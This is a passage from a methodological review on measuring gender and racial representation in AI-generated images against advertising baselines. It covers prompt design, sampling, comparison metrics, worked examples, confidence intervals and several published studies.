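**Countries.** Much of the record is American or European, and foreign figures can mislead in either direction. In 2019, people of colour made up 24.1% of characters in the Swedish advertisements, against 38.6% at Cannes. The Swedish figure was still close to the country's own make-up, as far as foreign background can stand in for colour, since 25.9% of Sweden's population had a foreign background. In Asia, local media may follow Western examples. AlDahoul and colleagues found white models on 86% of *Vogue Japan*'s covers. A generator that gave Japanese users mostly white faces would match that record but look nothing like Japan's population.

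**Advertisements made and seen.** Roßner and Eisend counted each advertisement once, however often it ran. Other researchers choose advertisements by audience. For the YouTube study, the Geena Davis Institute took the 100 most-watched advertisements in each of 11 industries and could code 978. Nearly 40% of the characters were people of colour. In the 439 advertisements with mostly American viewers, the figure was 31%, when about 40% of Americans were people of colour. Latino characters made up 6%, compared with 18% of the population.

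Advertisements can also be weighted by spending to estimate what people see, and CreativeX's figures allow a rough check on how much this matters. Characters with the lightest skin received four times as much advertising money as those with the deepest, but there were also 3.3 times as many of them, so spending per character differed by only about 20%. For this one trait and set of brands, then, counting advertisements made gives nearly the same answer as counting money spent. Nobody has published a similar check for television airings.

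Studies also define demographic categories differently. The Swedish coders counted people as older from age 50 and the Cannes coders from 60, so Komm warns that the two age figures can't be compared. The racial categories came from the United States and fitted Sweden badly. Komm couldn't tell whether the characters coded as Indigenous were Sami, Native American or a mixture. The problem gets worse over longer periods. Connecting Kassarjian's figures from the 1940s to a recent study requires merging all the newer racial categories into "Black" and "not Black".

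Software helps by applying the same rules to every decade, but two programs can disagree about the same pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues examined web advertisements from the same collection that Aghazadeh and Kovashka used. The two teams nearly agree on race, with white people at 74% and 73%. On gender, Aghazadeh and Kovashka's classifier labelled 64% of the people as men, while AlDahoul and colleagues found that slightly more advertisements contained women than men. Both results could be right, because the teams chose and counted the pictures differently. But a generator that produced 55% men would look skewed towards women by the first count and towards men by the second.

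A baseline for portrayal is even harder to establish than a headcount, as the findings on leadership show. In the most-watched YouTube advertisements, characters of colour were nearly three times as likely as white characters to appear as leaders. In the Swedish advertisements of 2020, 12.5% of white characters were leaders, compared with 1.4% of characters of colour. CreativeX found that characters with lighter skin were 5.6 times as likely to be in leadership roles as those with deeper skin. These studies differ in country, period and trait, since skin tone isn't the same as race, and each used its own definition of a leader. The Swedish figures also come from about 50 advertisements a year, so a handful of commercials could account for much of that gap. A portrayal baseline is therefore less reliable than a headcount, and anyone who needs one should probably use the same coders for the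 advertisements and the generated pictures.

### Choosing a baseline

It follows that "the advertising record" is a collection of baselines, and a researcher has to pick one to suit the question.

| Question about a generator | Suitable baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cast people as advertisers do now? | Recent ordinary advertisements from one country, each counted once | Needs a fresh sample every few years; few countries have one |
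| Does it repeat the imbalances of the past? | A long archive that one team coded by one set of rules, split by decade | Often covers one magazine and its readers |
| Would its pictures change what audiences see? | Advertisements weighted by airings, views or spending | Companies hold most of the data |
| Does it tie men and women to particular products? | Separate figures for each product, as in Bellet and Pocchiari's study | Covers only American television |
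| Does it match the work the industry admires? | Award shortlists | Small samples that swing from year to year |

For questions about the past, advertising archives can go back a long way. *The Economist Historical Advertisements* (Kluge, 2021) used software to find faces in the magazine's advertisements from 1843 to 2014. The magazine addressed a narrow, prosperous readership for most of that time, so the faces are evidence of how advertisers pictured those readers and would be a poor baseline for images of nurses or bus drivers.

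None of these baselines quite fits "a person driving a new car". The closest evidence is in the YouTube study. Asian characters appeared more often in car advertisements than in those of any other industry, but they were about half as likely as other characters to be driving. A baseline that counts everyone in car advertisements could therefore lead a researcher to expect too many Asian drivers from a generator. To measure how advertisers cast drivers, the researcher would have to go back to the advertisements and count only the people in the driver's seat.

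## How can generated images be compared fairly with an advertising baseline?

A comparison between a generator and a set of advertisements is fair if the generator was given roughly the same task as the art directors and the researcher counted both sets of pictures by the same rules. Writing the prompts takes most of the effort.

### Turning advertisements into prompts

Advertising agencies work from a brief, in which the client explains what the advertisement should achieve. Real briefs would make the best prompts, but companies seldom publish them, so researchers usually have to reconstruct them from the finished advertisements. Aghazadeh and Kovashka included message statements of the form "I should [action] because [reason]" in their prompts and gave no instructions about who should appear.

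Prompts like these give the generator a specific product and selling point, which the art director also had. But the statement can still hint at demographics. "I should buy this car because it will protect my children" doesn't mention gender, but it suggests a parent, and a generator may well draw a mother. The researcher should remove words such as "mum" but keep the selling point, because the agency had that too.

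Real briefs are harder to use as prompts because they usually name a target audience, such as women aged 25 to 40. Deleting the audience gives the generator less information than the agency had, but keeping it means the prompt is no longer underspecified. It probably makes sense to run both versions, since the one without the audience measures the generator's default and the one with it measures how well the generator follows a casting instruction. The baseline for the default should exclude advertisements whose briefs fixed the gender, such as those for maternity wear.

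*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in various occupations with its training data. The generator seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalances in the data, but some of the training captions mentioned gender and the prompts didn't. The exaggeration disappeared when the comparison included only training images whose captions had no gender words.

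The product mix has to match too, because advertisers cast more men for some products and more women for others. The simplest solution is to generate the same number of pictures for every product category, so that each result is equally precise, and then weight each result by the category's share of the advertisements.

Each category has to mean the same thing in the generated images and in the baseline. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared generated pictures of a "cleaner" with American labour statistics, which count janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) separately from maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89% women). They used a weighted average of 46% and warned readers to treat it with caution. A "car" category that mixes sports cars with family vans would have the same weakness.

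### Running the generator

The researcher then has to keep the generator constant. This is easiest with models that run on the researcher's own machine. Gupta and Brown gave four versions of Stable Diffusion the same number of computing steps, picture size and guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. They also used the same 20 seeds, the numbers that determine each picture's random starting point.

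Commercial services disclose less about their settings and allow less control over them, so researchers should at least record the exact version name and the test dates, as *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) did. Automatic prompt rewriting also counts as a setting. When Aghazadeh and Kovashka had a language model expand the prompts for one generator, the share of men among the people shown fell from 84% to 62%.

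Studies differ widely in how many pictures they make per prompt. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists nine earlier studies that made between 6 and 10,000, and uses 100 itself. Dai and colleagues made three, which was enough for their purpose of telling a consistent lean from a fluke, but too few to distinguish a 30% share from a 60% share.

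Image services refuse some prompts, and the refusals may not be random. In Contreras's test, Amazon's Titan Image Generator v2 refused nine of 75 prompts, all for occupations that mostly men hold. Men were 48.5% of the people in the pictures it did make. If the nine missing pictures had shown men as often as the model's other pictures of such occupations, the figure would have been about 52%. The researcher should therefore report refusals by category, next to the result.

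The last step is to code the generated pictures with the codebook used for the advertisements, including its exclusions. Roßner and Eisend's rules, for example, would also exclude generated cartoons and pictures without people. Ideally, the same coders handle both sets in random order. The comparison assumes that they are as reliable on generated pictures as on photographs.

### Portraits and crowded scenes

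Many tests of image generators use prompts for images of one person. Mucher and colleagues asked for a portrait of exactly one person looking at the camera with a neutral expression and a clean background, like an ID photo. This format makes race and skin tone easier to classify, and it suits their census baseline, because a census counts individuals. But advertisements rarely look like ID photos, and many show several people together.

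The share of men in generated pictures can depend on how many people each picture shows. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, took 25 prompts from the topics of real university courses and ran each ten times. GPT Image 2 drew 134 people alone, and 125 of them (93%) were men. Of the 460 people it drew in groups, 240 (52%) were men. Prompts about debugging or databases tended to produce a lone figure, while prompts about teamwork produced groups, so the number of people varied with the subject of the picture.

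Testing GPT Image 2 only with portraits would therefore show far more men than in most advertising baselines, while testing it only with groups might show almost no difference. A fair comparison weights the portrait and group rates by the shares of people in the advertisements who appear alone and with others. If 30% appear alone, GPT Image 2's combined rate is about 64% men.

Other generators behave differently. In examples from *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), an unmodified generator drew groups of people who looked alike, and four earlier correction methods changed this only slightly. Portrait results therefore don't predict group results in any consistent direction.

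One solution is to match on the number of people, as with product category, and compare solo advertisements with solo pictures and group advertisements with group pictures. Another is to leave the number of people unspecified in the prompt and report how many the generator draws as a finding about portrayal. If food advertisements show families at dinner and a generator shows one woman at a stove, that difference matters even if the two sets have the same percentage of women.

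In group scenes, researchers have to count everyone. In one experiment, *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) reported men's and women's shares of all the faces in pictures that averaged between 3.2 and 3.5 faces. Shares of faces can be compared with Roßner and Eisend's shares of characters.

Group scenes also make it possible to compare roles. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) asked DALL-E 3 for two people in one picture, one in a more powerful position than the other. It left out Stable Diffusion because that model usually failed to draw two people. A similar test for car advertisements would ask for a driver and a passenger.

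### The measures

In the formulas below, *p* is a group's share of the people in the generated pictures and *b* is its share in the baseline.

**Percentage-point gap**

gap = *p* − *b*

If women are 30% of the people in the advertisements and 15% of those in the generated pictures, the gap is −15 percentage points. A negative gap means that the generator shows the group less often than the advertisements do. The order of subtraction needs stating because Gupta and Brown subtract the baseline from the generated share, while *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) does the reverse. The same finding is therefore negative in one paper and positive in the other.

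**Representation ratio**

ratio = *p* / *b*

In the same example the ratio is 0.5. Ratios are easy to understand and work well for groups of moderate size, but when the baseline share is tiny, small differences produce large ratios. If a group is 1% of the people in advertisements and 3% in the generated pictures, the gap is only 2 points but the ratio is 3. With 100 generated people, one more or one fewer member of the group changes that ratio by 1. If the group never appears in the advertisements, the ratio is undefined.

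Extreme ratios also distort averages. In Roßner and Eisend's meta-analysis, the mean ratio was 9.38 and the standard deviation was 47.75, almost certainly because of the four estimates for white people in East Asia. In their statistical model, the ratio was about 225 higher for white minorities than for other minorities. If four of the 107 ratios were 226 and the other 103 were exactly 1, the mean would be 9.4 and the standard deviation about 43, close to the published figures. The typical ratio could therefore have been near 1 even though the average was above 9.

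Researchers can report the median ratio, or the gap between the two shares when the baseline share is below a few per cent. They should also show both shares next to any ratio, because the ratio depends on which group they choose. If women's share falls from 20% to 10%, the ratio is 0.5 for women but 1.125 for men, so the same change looks much larger when measured for women.

**Total variation distance**

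distance = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *b*₁| + |*p*₂ − *b*₂| + … )

This formula handles several categories at once by adding up their absolute gaps and halving the sum. Suppose the people in the advertisements are 65% white, 15% Black, 10% Asian and 10% other, and those in the generated pictures are 80%, 5%, 10% and 5%. The gaps are 15, 10, 0 and 5 points, which add up to 30, so the distance is 0.15. This means that 15 of every 100 people in the generated pictures would have to change category to match the advertisements.

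The distance doesn't show which groups gain or lose, so the individual gaps should be reported with it. Unlike the signed gap, it is also biased upward. Two samples from the same distribution nearly always differ a little by chance, and because the formula ignores the direction of these differences, they add up instead of cancelling out.

*DefaultShift* simulated two generators with identical defaults, using 64 pictures from each. The true distance between them was 0, but the formula gave about 0.2 on average. The paper corrects this by drawing two random samples from the same generator's pictures, measuring the distance between them, repeating this many times, and subtracting the average from the original result. This reduced the error in the simulations to less than 0.01. For an advertising study, the researcher could draw the two samples from the advertisements.

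**Amplification**

amplification = ((*p* − 0.5) / (*b* − 0.5) − 1) × 100%

This formula, from Contreras, measures how much further the generated pictures are from an even split than the baseline is, as a percentage of the baseline's distance. If men are 70% of the people in car advertisements, they are 20 points above half. If they are 85% in the generated pictures, they are 35 points above half, and amplification is 75%. A result of 0 means the imbalance is the same size, a result between 0 and −100% means it is smaller, and a result below −100% means it has reversed.

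The formula has the same problem as the ratio because it divides by the baseline's distance from 50%. With a baseline of 51%, a small change becomes a very large percentage, and with a baseline of exactly 50%, the result is undefined. *A Large Scale Analysis* avoids the division by checking only whether the majority's share grew or shrank.

Claims of amplification also need a stated baseline. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data, whereas Contreras used labour statistics. A generator could amplify workforce imbalances while matching those in its training data, or the reverse.

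### A worked example

Suppose 20% of the advertisements in a baseline are for cars, 30% for beauty products and 50% for food. To keep the arithmetic simple, each picture shows one person.

| Category | Share of advertisements | Women in advertisements | Women in generated pictures | Gap (points) | Ratio | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 20% | 30% | 15% | −15 | 0.50 | +75% |
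| Beauty | 30% | 80% | 90% | +10 | 1.13 | +33% |
| Food | 50% | 50% | 45% | −5 | 0.90 | undefined |
| Weighted total | 100% | 55% | 52.5% | −2.5 | 0.95 | −50% |

The total for the advertisements is 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 50, or 55%. The same sum for the generated pictures gives 52.5%. A researcher who looked only at the totals would find a gap of 2.5 points and might conclude that the pictures and the advertisements have similar demographics.

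But the generator halves the share of women in car pictures and makes beauty pictures even more female than the advertisements. These differences cancel out in the total. To keep them, the researcher can take the absolute gap in each category before averaging:

weighted average absolute gap = 0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 points

The amplification column shows the same problem more clearly. The generator exaggerates the imbalance in both categories that have one, but in the total it appears to halve the imbalance, because 52.5% is half as far from an even split as 55%.

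This also happens with real generators. In Contreras's test, Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 46.7% of its pictures, which is close to half, but it amplified the imbalances in American labour statistics by 44%, more than any of the other 12 models. It drew men in 96% of the pictures for occupations that men dominate and in 4% of those for occupations that women dominate.

The example also shows why the product mix has to match the baseline's. If the researcher had made 60% of the generated pictures from beauty briefs and 20% each from cars and food, women would have made up 66% of the people shown. The generator would then seem to overrepresent women by 11 points, although nothing about it had changed.

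### How much could be chance?

Suppose the 15% for cars comes from 100 pictures, 15 of which show women. Another 100 pictures from the same generator might have shown 11 or 20. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with any such result. For a share it is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

*n* is the number of pictures. With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 3.6 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 8% to 22%.

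That interval is an approximation, and it works badly for shares near 0 or 100%. With two women in 100 pictures, it would run from −0.7% to 4.7%, but a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this by including all the true shares that could plausibly have produced the observed result. For 15 women in 100 pictures, it runs from about 9% to 23%. The advertising share of 30% is outside both intervals, so chance variation in the generated pictures probably doesn't explain the car result.

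The Wilson intervals for the other two categories, with 100 pictures each, are 83% to 94% for beauty and 36% to 55% for food. The beauty baseline of 80% is just below its interval. The food baseline of 50% is well inside its interval, so the 5-point gap may be due to chance.

The average absolute gap is too high for the same reason as the total variation distance. If the generator had matched the advertisements in all three categories, 100 pictures per category would still have produced an average absolute gap of about 3.7 points. The 8.5 points in the example are well above that, but a gap of 4 points would not be evidence of a difference.

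So far the baseline has counted as exact, which is reasonable for a census but not for a sample of advertisements. Suppose the 30% for cars came from 60 advertisements. The standard error of that figure is 5.9 points, larger than the generator's. For the difference between two independent samples, the standard errors combine like this:

standard error of the gap = √(3.6² + 5.9²) = 6.9 points

The gap of −15 points then has a 95% interval of about −28 to −1, so it is probably still real but could be very small. Generating another thousand car pictures would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the advertisements.

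### Counting briefs instead of pictures

All these intervals treat the pictures as independent, but pictures from one brief aren't, and neither are characters in one commercial. The pictures share a product, setting and wording, along with any associations the generator has with these features.

Suppose the 100 car pictures came from five briefs, with 20 pictures each. One brief, about the school run, produced 15 women, and the other four produced none. The overall share is still 15%, but it depends on one brief. If the researcher had left out the school run, the share would have been 0%. If two of the five briefs had each produced 15 women, it would have been 30%, the same as the advertising share.

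The remedy is to resample by brief. Resampling, or bootstrapping, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Here the researcher draws five briefs at random from the five, allowing repeats, keeps all 20 pictures for each, and recalculates the share. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval, which runs from 0% to 45%. Five briefs are too few for that interval to be reliable, but it reflects the uncertainty far better than 9% to 23%.

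Resampling individual pictures from the pool of 100 would miss the problem, because each new sample would again contain about 15 women. For the same reason, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, resampled groups of related outputs rather than single outputs.

Resampling by brief also deals with group scenes, because it keeps the people in each picture together.

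For planning a study, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for how much grouping inflates the variance, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of pictures per brief, and *r* is the intraclass correlation. The correlation measures how alike pictures from the same brief are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of pictures by the design effect gives the number of independent pictures that would be equally informative. The table uses a share of 15% and an invented value of 0.3 for *r*.

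| Briefs | Pictures per brief | Design effect | Equivalent independent pictures | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 15 | ±18 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 45 | ±10 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.3 | 77 | ±8 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | ±7 |

All four designs use 100 pictures, so for estimating an overall share, more briefs are better than more pictures per brief. Miller makes the same point about asking a language model one question several times. If the true rates for different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

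With one picture per brief, a researcher can't tell whether a particular brief has a strong default. Several pictures for each of many briefs is a reasonable compromise if the researcher wants to know that too.

Published margins of error often ignore that images are grouped by prompt wording. Gupta and Brown give a margin of ±9.8 points for an occupation, based on 100 images, but those images came from five wordings. For their newest model, men's share varied between wordings with a standard deviation of about 13 points on average, which implies a margin of roughly ±16 points for five wordings.

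Mucher and colleagues report an average total variation distance of 0.310 for one generator, with an interval from 0.309 to 0.320. Their standard deviation of 0.174 seems to describe the spread between their 150 prompts. If so, an interval calculated across prompts would run from about 0.28 to 0.34.

A reader who has only a published percentage can still make a cautious estimate of its uncertainty by using the number of prompts, rather than outputs, as the sample size. Where *Emergent Misalignment* had kept only an overall rate for 670 outputs, it calculated the Wilson interval as if there had been 52 observations, the number of prompts. If a study reports 15% women from 20 briefs, the same method gives an interval of about 5% to 36%, however many pictures the study made.

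### Keeping each advertisement with its pictures

When every prompt comes from a real advertisement, the researcher can resample each advertisement together with its generated pictures. A sample that happens to include many advertisements for children's products will probably have more women in both the advertisements and the generated pictures, so much of this chance variation cancels out when one share of women is subtracted from the other. If the two shares vary equally and their correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

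*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) used a similar design to compare prompts in different languages. It drew 160 scenarios at random with replacement, kept all the outputs from each scenario together, and recalculated the difference, repeating this process 5,000 times. An advertising study would also need to draw separately within each product category so that every round keeps the 20%, 30% and 50% mix.

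Studies with many categories also risk false alarms. At the 95% level, about one comparison in 20 will look like a real difference when none exists. Ten product categories with four demographic groups each make 40 comparisons, so about two false alarms are likely. *Whose Values Are Generated?* widened its intervals so that the confidence level of about 95% applied to all 36 estimates in a set together.

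The worked example has only three categories, so it needs only a small adjustment. Dividing the 5% risk of error by three widens the interval to about 8% to 25% for cars and about 81% to 95% for beauty. The advertising shares, 30% for cars and 80% for beauty, still fall outside these intervals, though the beauty share only just does. This holds only if each of the 100 pictures in a category came from a separate brief.

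## What have direct comparisons with advertising found?

Very few researchers have compared counts of people in generated pictures and real advertisements. Aghazadeh and Kovashka came closest, by prompting generators with the messages of real advertisements. Others have applied coding schemes from advertising research to generated pictures, but compared the results with an even split or stock photographs, or used no specific baseline. Their findings often conflict, largely because they prompted for different pictures or studied pictures that someone had already selected.

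### The same message, real and generated

The real advertisements came from PittAd, a collection of advertising images that Kovashka and other researchers published in 2017. PittAd sorts the images by topic, from cars and clothing to public service topics such as smoking and human rights, and includes statements of the advertisements' messages. Aghazadeh and Kovashka used a plain prompt to ask DALL-E 3, Flux and AuraFlow for an advertisement conveying each statement. For AuraFlow, they also tried having the language model Llama 3 first expand the statement into a detailed description of an advertisement.

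They then ran DeepFace, a free program that estimates gender and race from faces, on the real and the generated pictures. The table's last column gives the total variation distance between each racial mix and that of the real advertisements, calculated from the published percentages.

| Pictures | Men | White | Black | Asian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Sum of race shares | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
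| Real advertisements | 64% | 73% | 13% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 99% | |
| Flux | 59% | 56% | 10% | 19% | 11% | 4% | 100% | 0.21 |
| DALL-E 3 | 75% | 60% | 2% | 17% | 6% | 10% | 95% | 0.24 |
| AuraFlow | 84% | 70% | 8% | 10% | 4% | 4% | 96% | 0.08 |
| AuraFlow, expanded prompts | 62% | 43% | 18% | 26% | 8% | 3% | 98% | 0.30 |

Some of the race shares add up to less than 100%. Most of the remainder is probably faces that DeepFace labeled Indian, a category the published table leaves out. The distances treat the remainder as a separate group, and ignoring it would lower each distance by 0.02 or less.

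AuraFlow's racial mix was the closest to that of the real advertisements, but its share of men was the furthest from theirs. When Llama 3 expanded the prompts, the share of men came within two percentage points of the real figure, but the racial mix became the most different of all. The image generator was the same both times, so the wording of the prompts must have determined much of who appeared in the images.

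Aghazadeh and Kovashka conclude that the generators reduced the bias towards white people and improved diversity. The white share fell every time, but not every other group's share rose. DALL-E 3 cut the white share by 13 points and the Black share by 11, which gives Black people a representation ratio of about 0.15. Most of the increase was in people who looked Asian or Middle Eastern. Only the expanded prompts produced a larger share of Black people than the real advertisements had.

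### Topic by topic

The overall share of men hides large differences between topics. The table shows seven of the ten most common topics.

| Topic | Real | Flux | DALL-E 3 | AuraFlow | AuraFlow, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 50% | 100% | 75% | 86% | 70% |
| Shopping | 50% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 77% |
| Clothing | 42% | 38% | 63% | 66% | 52% |
| Beauty | 35% | 33% | 58% | 49% | 39% |
| Soda | 62% | 67% | 27% | 86% | 56% |
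| Human rights | 72% | 92% | nobody counted | 88% | 65% |
| Self-esteem | 63% | 27% | 100% | 65% | 58% |

In the five product topics in the table (cars, shopping, clothing, beauty and soda), the generated pictures had a larger share of men than the real advertisements in 16 of 20 comparisons. This looks more like a general lean towards men than an exaggeration of advertising stereotypes, which would produce more men with cars and more women with beauty products. Flux comes closest to that pattern, although its beauty figure is almost the same as the real one. The other three methods produced more men in both categories, and DALL-E 3's beauty pictures showed mostly men, while the real ones showed mostly women. The results could also mean that DeepFace mistakes generated women for men more often than it mistakes real ones.

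DeepFace evidently detected no people in DALL-E 3's human rights advertisements, since the published table gives 0% for all five racial groups as well as for men. The 0% for men is therefore not evidence that the images showed only women. DALL-E 3's 0% for men in smoking and domestic violence advertisements, and Flux's 0% in media and arts, may also mean that no people were detected.

These results also come from very few people. The paper gives only percentages, but it's possible to work out the smallest counts that fit them. For real shopping advertisements, 12 people would give exactly the published figures if six were men and six were women, and if 11 looked white and one looked Asian. For AuraFlow's human rights pictures, eight people would be enough. Multiples of these numbers would fit too, but small counts fit nearly every topic in both the gender and race tables, which would be unlikely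 if the samples were large.

The car result is weaker than it looks because some of the percentages could come from very few people. AuraFlow's 86% could be six men out of seven people, which gives a Wilson interval of 49% to 97%. DALL-E 3's 75% needs at least 55 people, which gives an interval of 62% to 84%. The 50% for real car advertisements could come from almost any even number of people. All four methods produced a higher share of men than the advertisements did, so the direction of the difference is probably right, but its size is unclear.

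Aghazadeh and Kovashka also report that Black people were generally more common in pictures for social causes than for clothing and shopping. They made up 25% of the people in AuraFlow's human rights pictures, but that could be two people out of eight, so this finding needs a larger sample.

The overall figures cover more topics and more people. With a few hundred people in the real advertisements, the 64% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus five points. The gaps for Flux (5 points) and the expanded prompts (2 points) could then be chance, but those for DALL-E 3 (11 points) and AuraFlow (20 points) are unlikely to be. For the racial mix, two samples of 400 people from the same population would typically be a distance of about 0.04 apart. AuraFlow's distance of 0.08 is not far above that, but the other three are much too large to be chance.

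### What the PittAd comparison can show

The study's main strength is that each prompt uses the message of a real advertisement, which removes much of the product-mix problem. Some of the problem remains because the overall shares depend on how many people each generator draws for each topic. For example, DALL-E 3 drew at least 117 people for clothing and apparently none for human rights.

PittAd's pictures come from the web, and Aghazadeh and Kovashka point out that they don't reflect print, television or streaming advertisements. The collection also appears to be mostly Western, based on an AI model's guesses about which countries the advertisements addressed. In a sample that people checked, the model's first guess was right 72% of the time. So the baseline describes online advertising in a few rich, mostly English-speaking countries, and is very weak evidence about advertising in Brazil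 or Japan.

Another limit is that PittAd dates from 2017, so it contains no advertisements from the last nine years, and casting has changed in that time. Among the Cannes shortlists and winners, the share of characters of colour rose from 38.6% in 2019 to 51.5% in 2025. A generator that shows fewer white people than PittAd may therefore be closer to today's advertisements than to those in the collection. The overall figures also can't support claims about particular decades, because they pool all the advertisements.

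The researchers used DeepFace to label both sets in the same way, and they report high accuracy, but they labeled only two genders and a few racial groups. The results show who appeared but not who was driving, giving instructions or lying on a rug, so they leave out most of what advertising researchers have argued about since Goffman.

Aghazadeh and Kovashka also had OpenAI's models create advertisements and then change only the race or gender of the main person. They asked several AI models which version was more persuasive. With no preference among the six racial groups, each would have won about 17% of the time. Ads showing white people won 27% of the time when GPT-4o judged the images, and 22% and 18% with two other models. The preference disappeared when language models judged written descriptions instead.

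The generators mostly drew men in car advertisements, but two of the three models judging the pictures preferred women, by 56% to 32% and 67% to 32%. The third preferred men. When a company generates fifty advertisements and lets a model choose the best one, both steps affect who appears in the final advertisement, and the second can counteract the first.

### Advertising codes on generated portraits

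Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, coded how men and women were portrayed, which can't be determined from PittAd's labels. They preregistered their hypotheses and generated 1,344 portraits in March and April 2025 with DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1. Every prompt began "color portrait photograph of a" and ended with "person", "competent person", "warm person", "man" or "woman".

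The first three endings did not specify gender, and the researchers coded gender by hand. The table shows the share of women, with each generator's figure based on 64 pictures.

| Prompt | DALL-E 3 | SDXL | Midjourney 6.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 48% | 88% | 84% | 73% |
| "warm person" | 45% | 81% | 88% | 71% |
| "competent person" | 28% | 0% | 42% | 23% |

Weinmann and colleagues expected "person" to produce mostly men, but it produced mostly women. Adding "warm" made no difference, perhaps because women were already so common, or because some generators took the word literally and drew people in woolly hats. Adding "competent" raised the share of men from 27% to 77%, a little less than three times as high. The team describes a man as about nine times more likely with this word, but nine is the ratio of the odds.

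The portrayal analysis used the 768 pictures whose prompts said "man" or "woman". This is a sensible design because it measures how a generator shows each gender, regardless of how often it produces that gender when the prompt doesn't specify one.

The first comparison was of facial prominence, the share of the picture the face takes up. Earlier researchers had found that men's faces tend to be more prominent than women's in painted portraits, photographs and television commercials. In the generated pictures, men's faces filled 13% of the frame on average and women's filled 10%. The difference appeared in pictures from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. It didn't appear in those from SDXL, apparently because the word "portrait" led it to produce a close view of the face for everyone.

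Head tilt is one of Goffman's signs of subordination. Women's heads tilted by 7.7 degrees on average and men's by 5.6. The difference was largest in DALL-E 3, small in SDXL and absent in Midjourney. The planned yes-or-no coding of smiles failed, but lip curvature measurements showed that women smiled more broadly than men in the two generators that produced smiles.

Weinmann and colleagues didn't code any advertisements, so these figures show a difference between men and women but not whether that difference is larger in advertising. The only historical comparison they mention for head tilt is a study of paintings from the 14th to the 20th century, which found differences similar to DALL-E 3's.

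One of their rules may also have hidden signs of Goffman's licensed withdrawal. They replaced any portrait of a man or woman whose face was covered or turned so far that only one eye was visible, which happened 59 times with Midjourney. If Midjourney produced such portraits of women more often than of men, the replacements would have removed evidence of that difference.

### Fashion campaigns, image banks and a Facebook group

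The other studies analyzed images that people had already selected. Shirley and Silchenko (2025), in *Breaking Gender Stereotypes?*, applied Goffman-inspired codes to promotional fashion campaigns made with AI. They found that the virtual models were fully clothed, stood in confident and independent postures and had various ethnicities, but that the campaigns still reinforced gender stereotypes in subtler forms.

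Those results correspond to the two categories that Kang added to Goffman's in the 1990s, body display and independence. The AI-made campaigns seem to have moved away from older fashion advertising in these two categories, which are also the ones a brand's critics notice first. Goffman's original categories include much smaller signs, such as a light touch or a lowered gaze, that an art director checking a campaign for stereotypes could easily miss.

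*AI, Stock Photography, and Image Banks* (Redondo-Arolas, Codina and colleagues, 2025) compared two stock photograph services, Shutterstock and Getty Images, with two sources of AI pictures, Lexica and the AI section of Adobe Stock. Stock photographs are a useful comparison because they are ready-made commercial images for people who don't want to commission their own. The researchers requested photographs of a smiling person in a landscape, in the city and on the beach, and kept the first 50 suitable pictures from each service for each request, 600 in total.

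The photograph services overrepresented women, while the AI sources came closer to an even split. White people predominated in every source, though the AI sources showed slightly more Black people. The AI sources tended to show younger people, while the photograph services emphasised adults. Nobody in the 600 pictures had a disability, and very few were working. Most were at leisure, often wearing make-up and accessories.

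In the companion chapter on method in *IA y bancos de imágenes*, Freixa, Redondo-Arolas and colleagues (2025) show how much the sample depended on the selection rules. They excluded pictures of groups, pictures without people and near-identical versions of the same shot, which the photograph services often supplied. About 60% of what the AI sources returned matched the request, compared with 45% for the photograph services. The sample therefore can't show how either kind of service portrays groups. The services' ranking of search results also affected who was in it.

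The least flattering result for image generators comes from pictures that ordinary users made and shared. *Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025) analyzed the content of AI images of women from a public Facebook group and reached the conclusion stated in its title. "Gender display" is Goffman's term for the poses and gestures he catalogued. The study of fashion campaigns used related ideas but gave a very different overall impression.

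Image generators seem to supply some of the Asian stereotypes before a user asks for them, so the group's members are probably not responsible for all of them. In *Imagining the Far East* (2025), East Asian users examined pictures from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and identified 18 biases in how the generators portrayed East Asian women, including sexualisation, Westernised looks and misused cultural symbols. The study was exploratory and recorded what users perceived, without counting the biases against a baseline.

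### Why the results differ

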